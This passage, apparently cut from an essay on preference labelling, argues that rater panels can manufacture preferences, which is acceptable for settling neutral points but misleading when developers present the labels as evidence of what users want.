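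Creating a preference in this way isn't always a mistake. Designers who want raters to extend the designers' own standard can settle a point on which nobody had an opinion, much as an editor picks one of two acceptable spellings. But a developer who presents the panel's labels as evidence of what users want is reporting an opinion that the panel produced.
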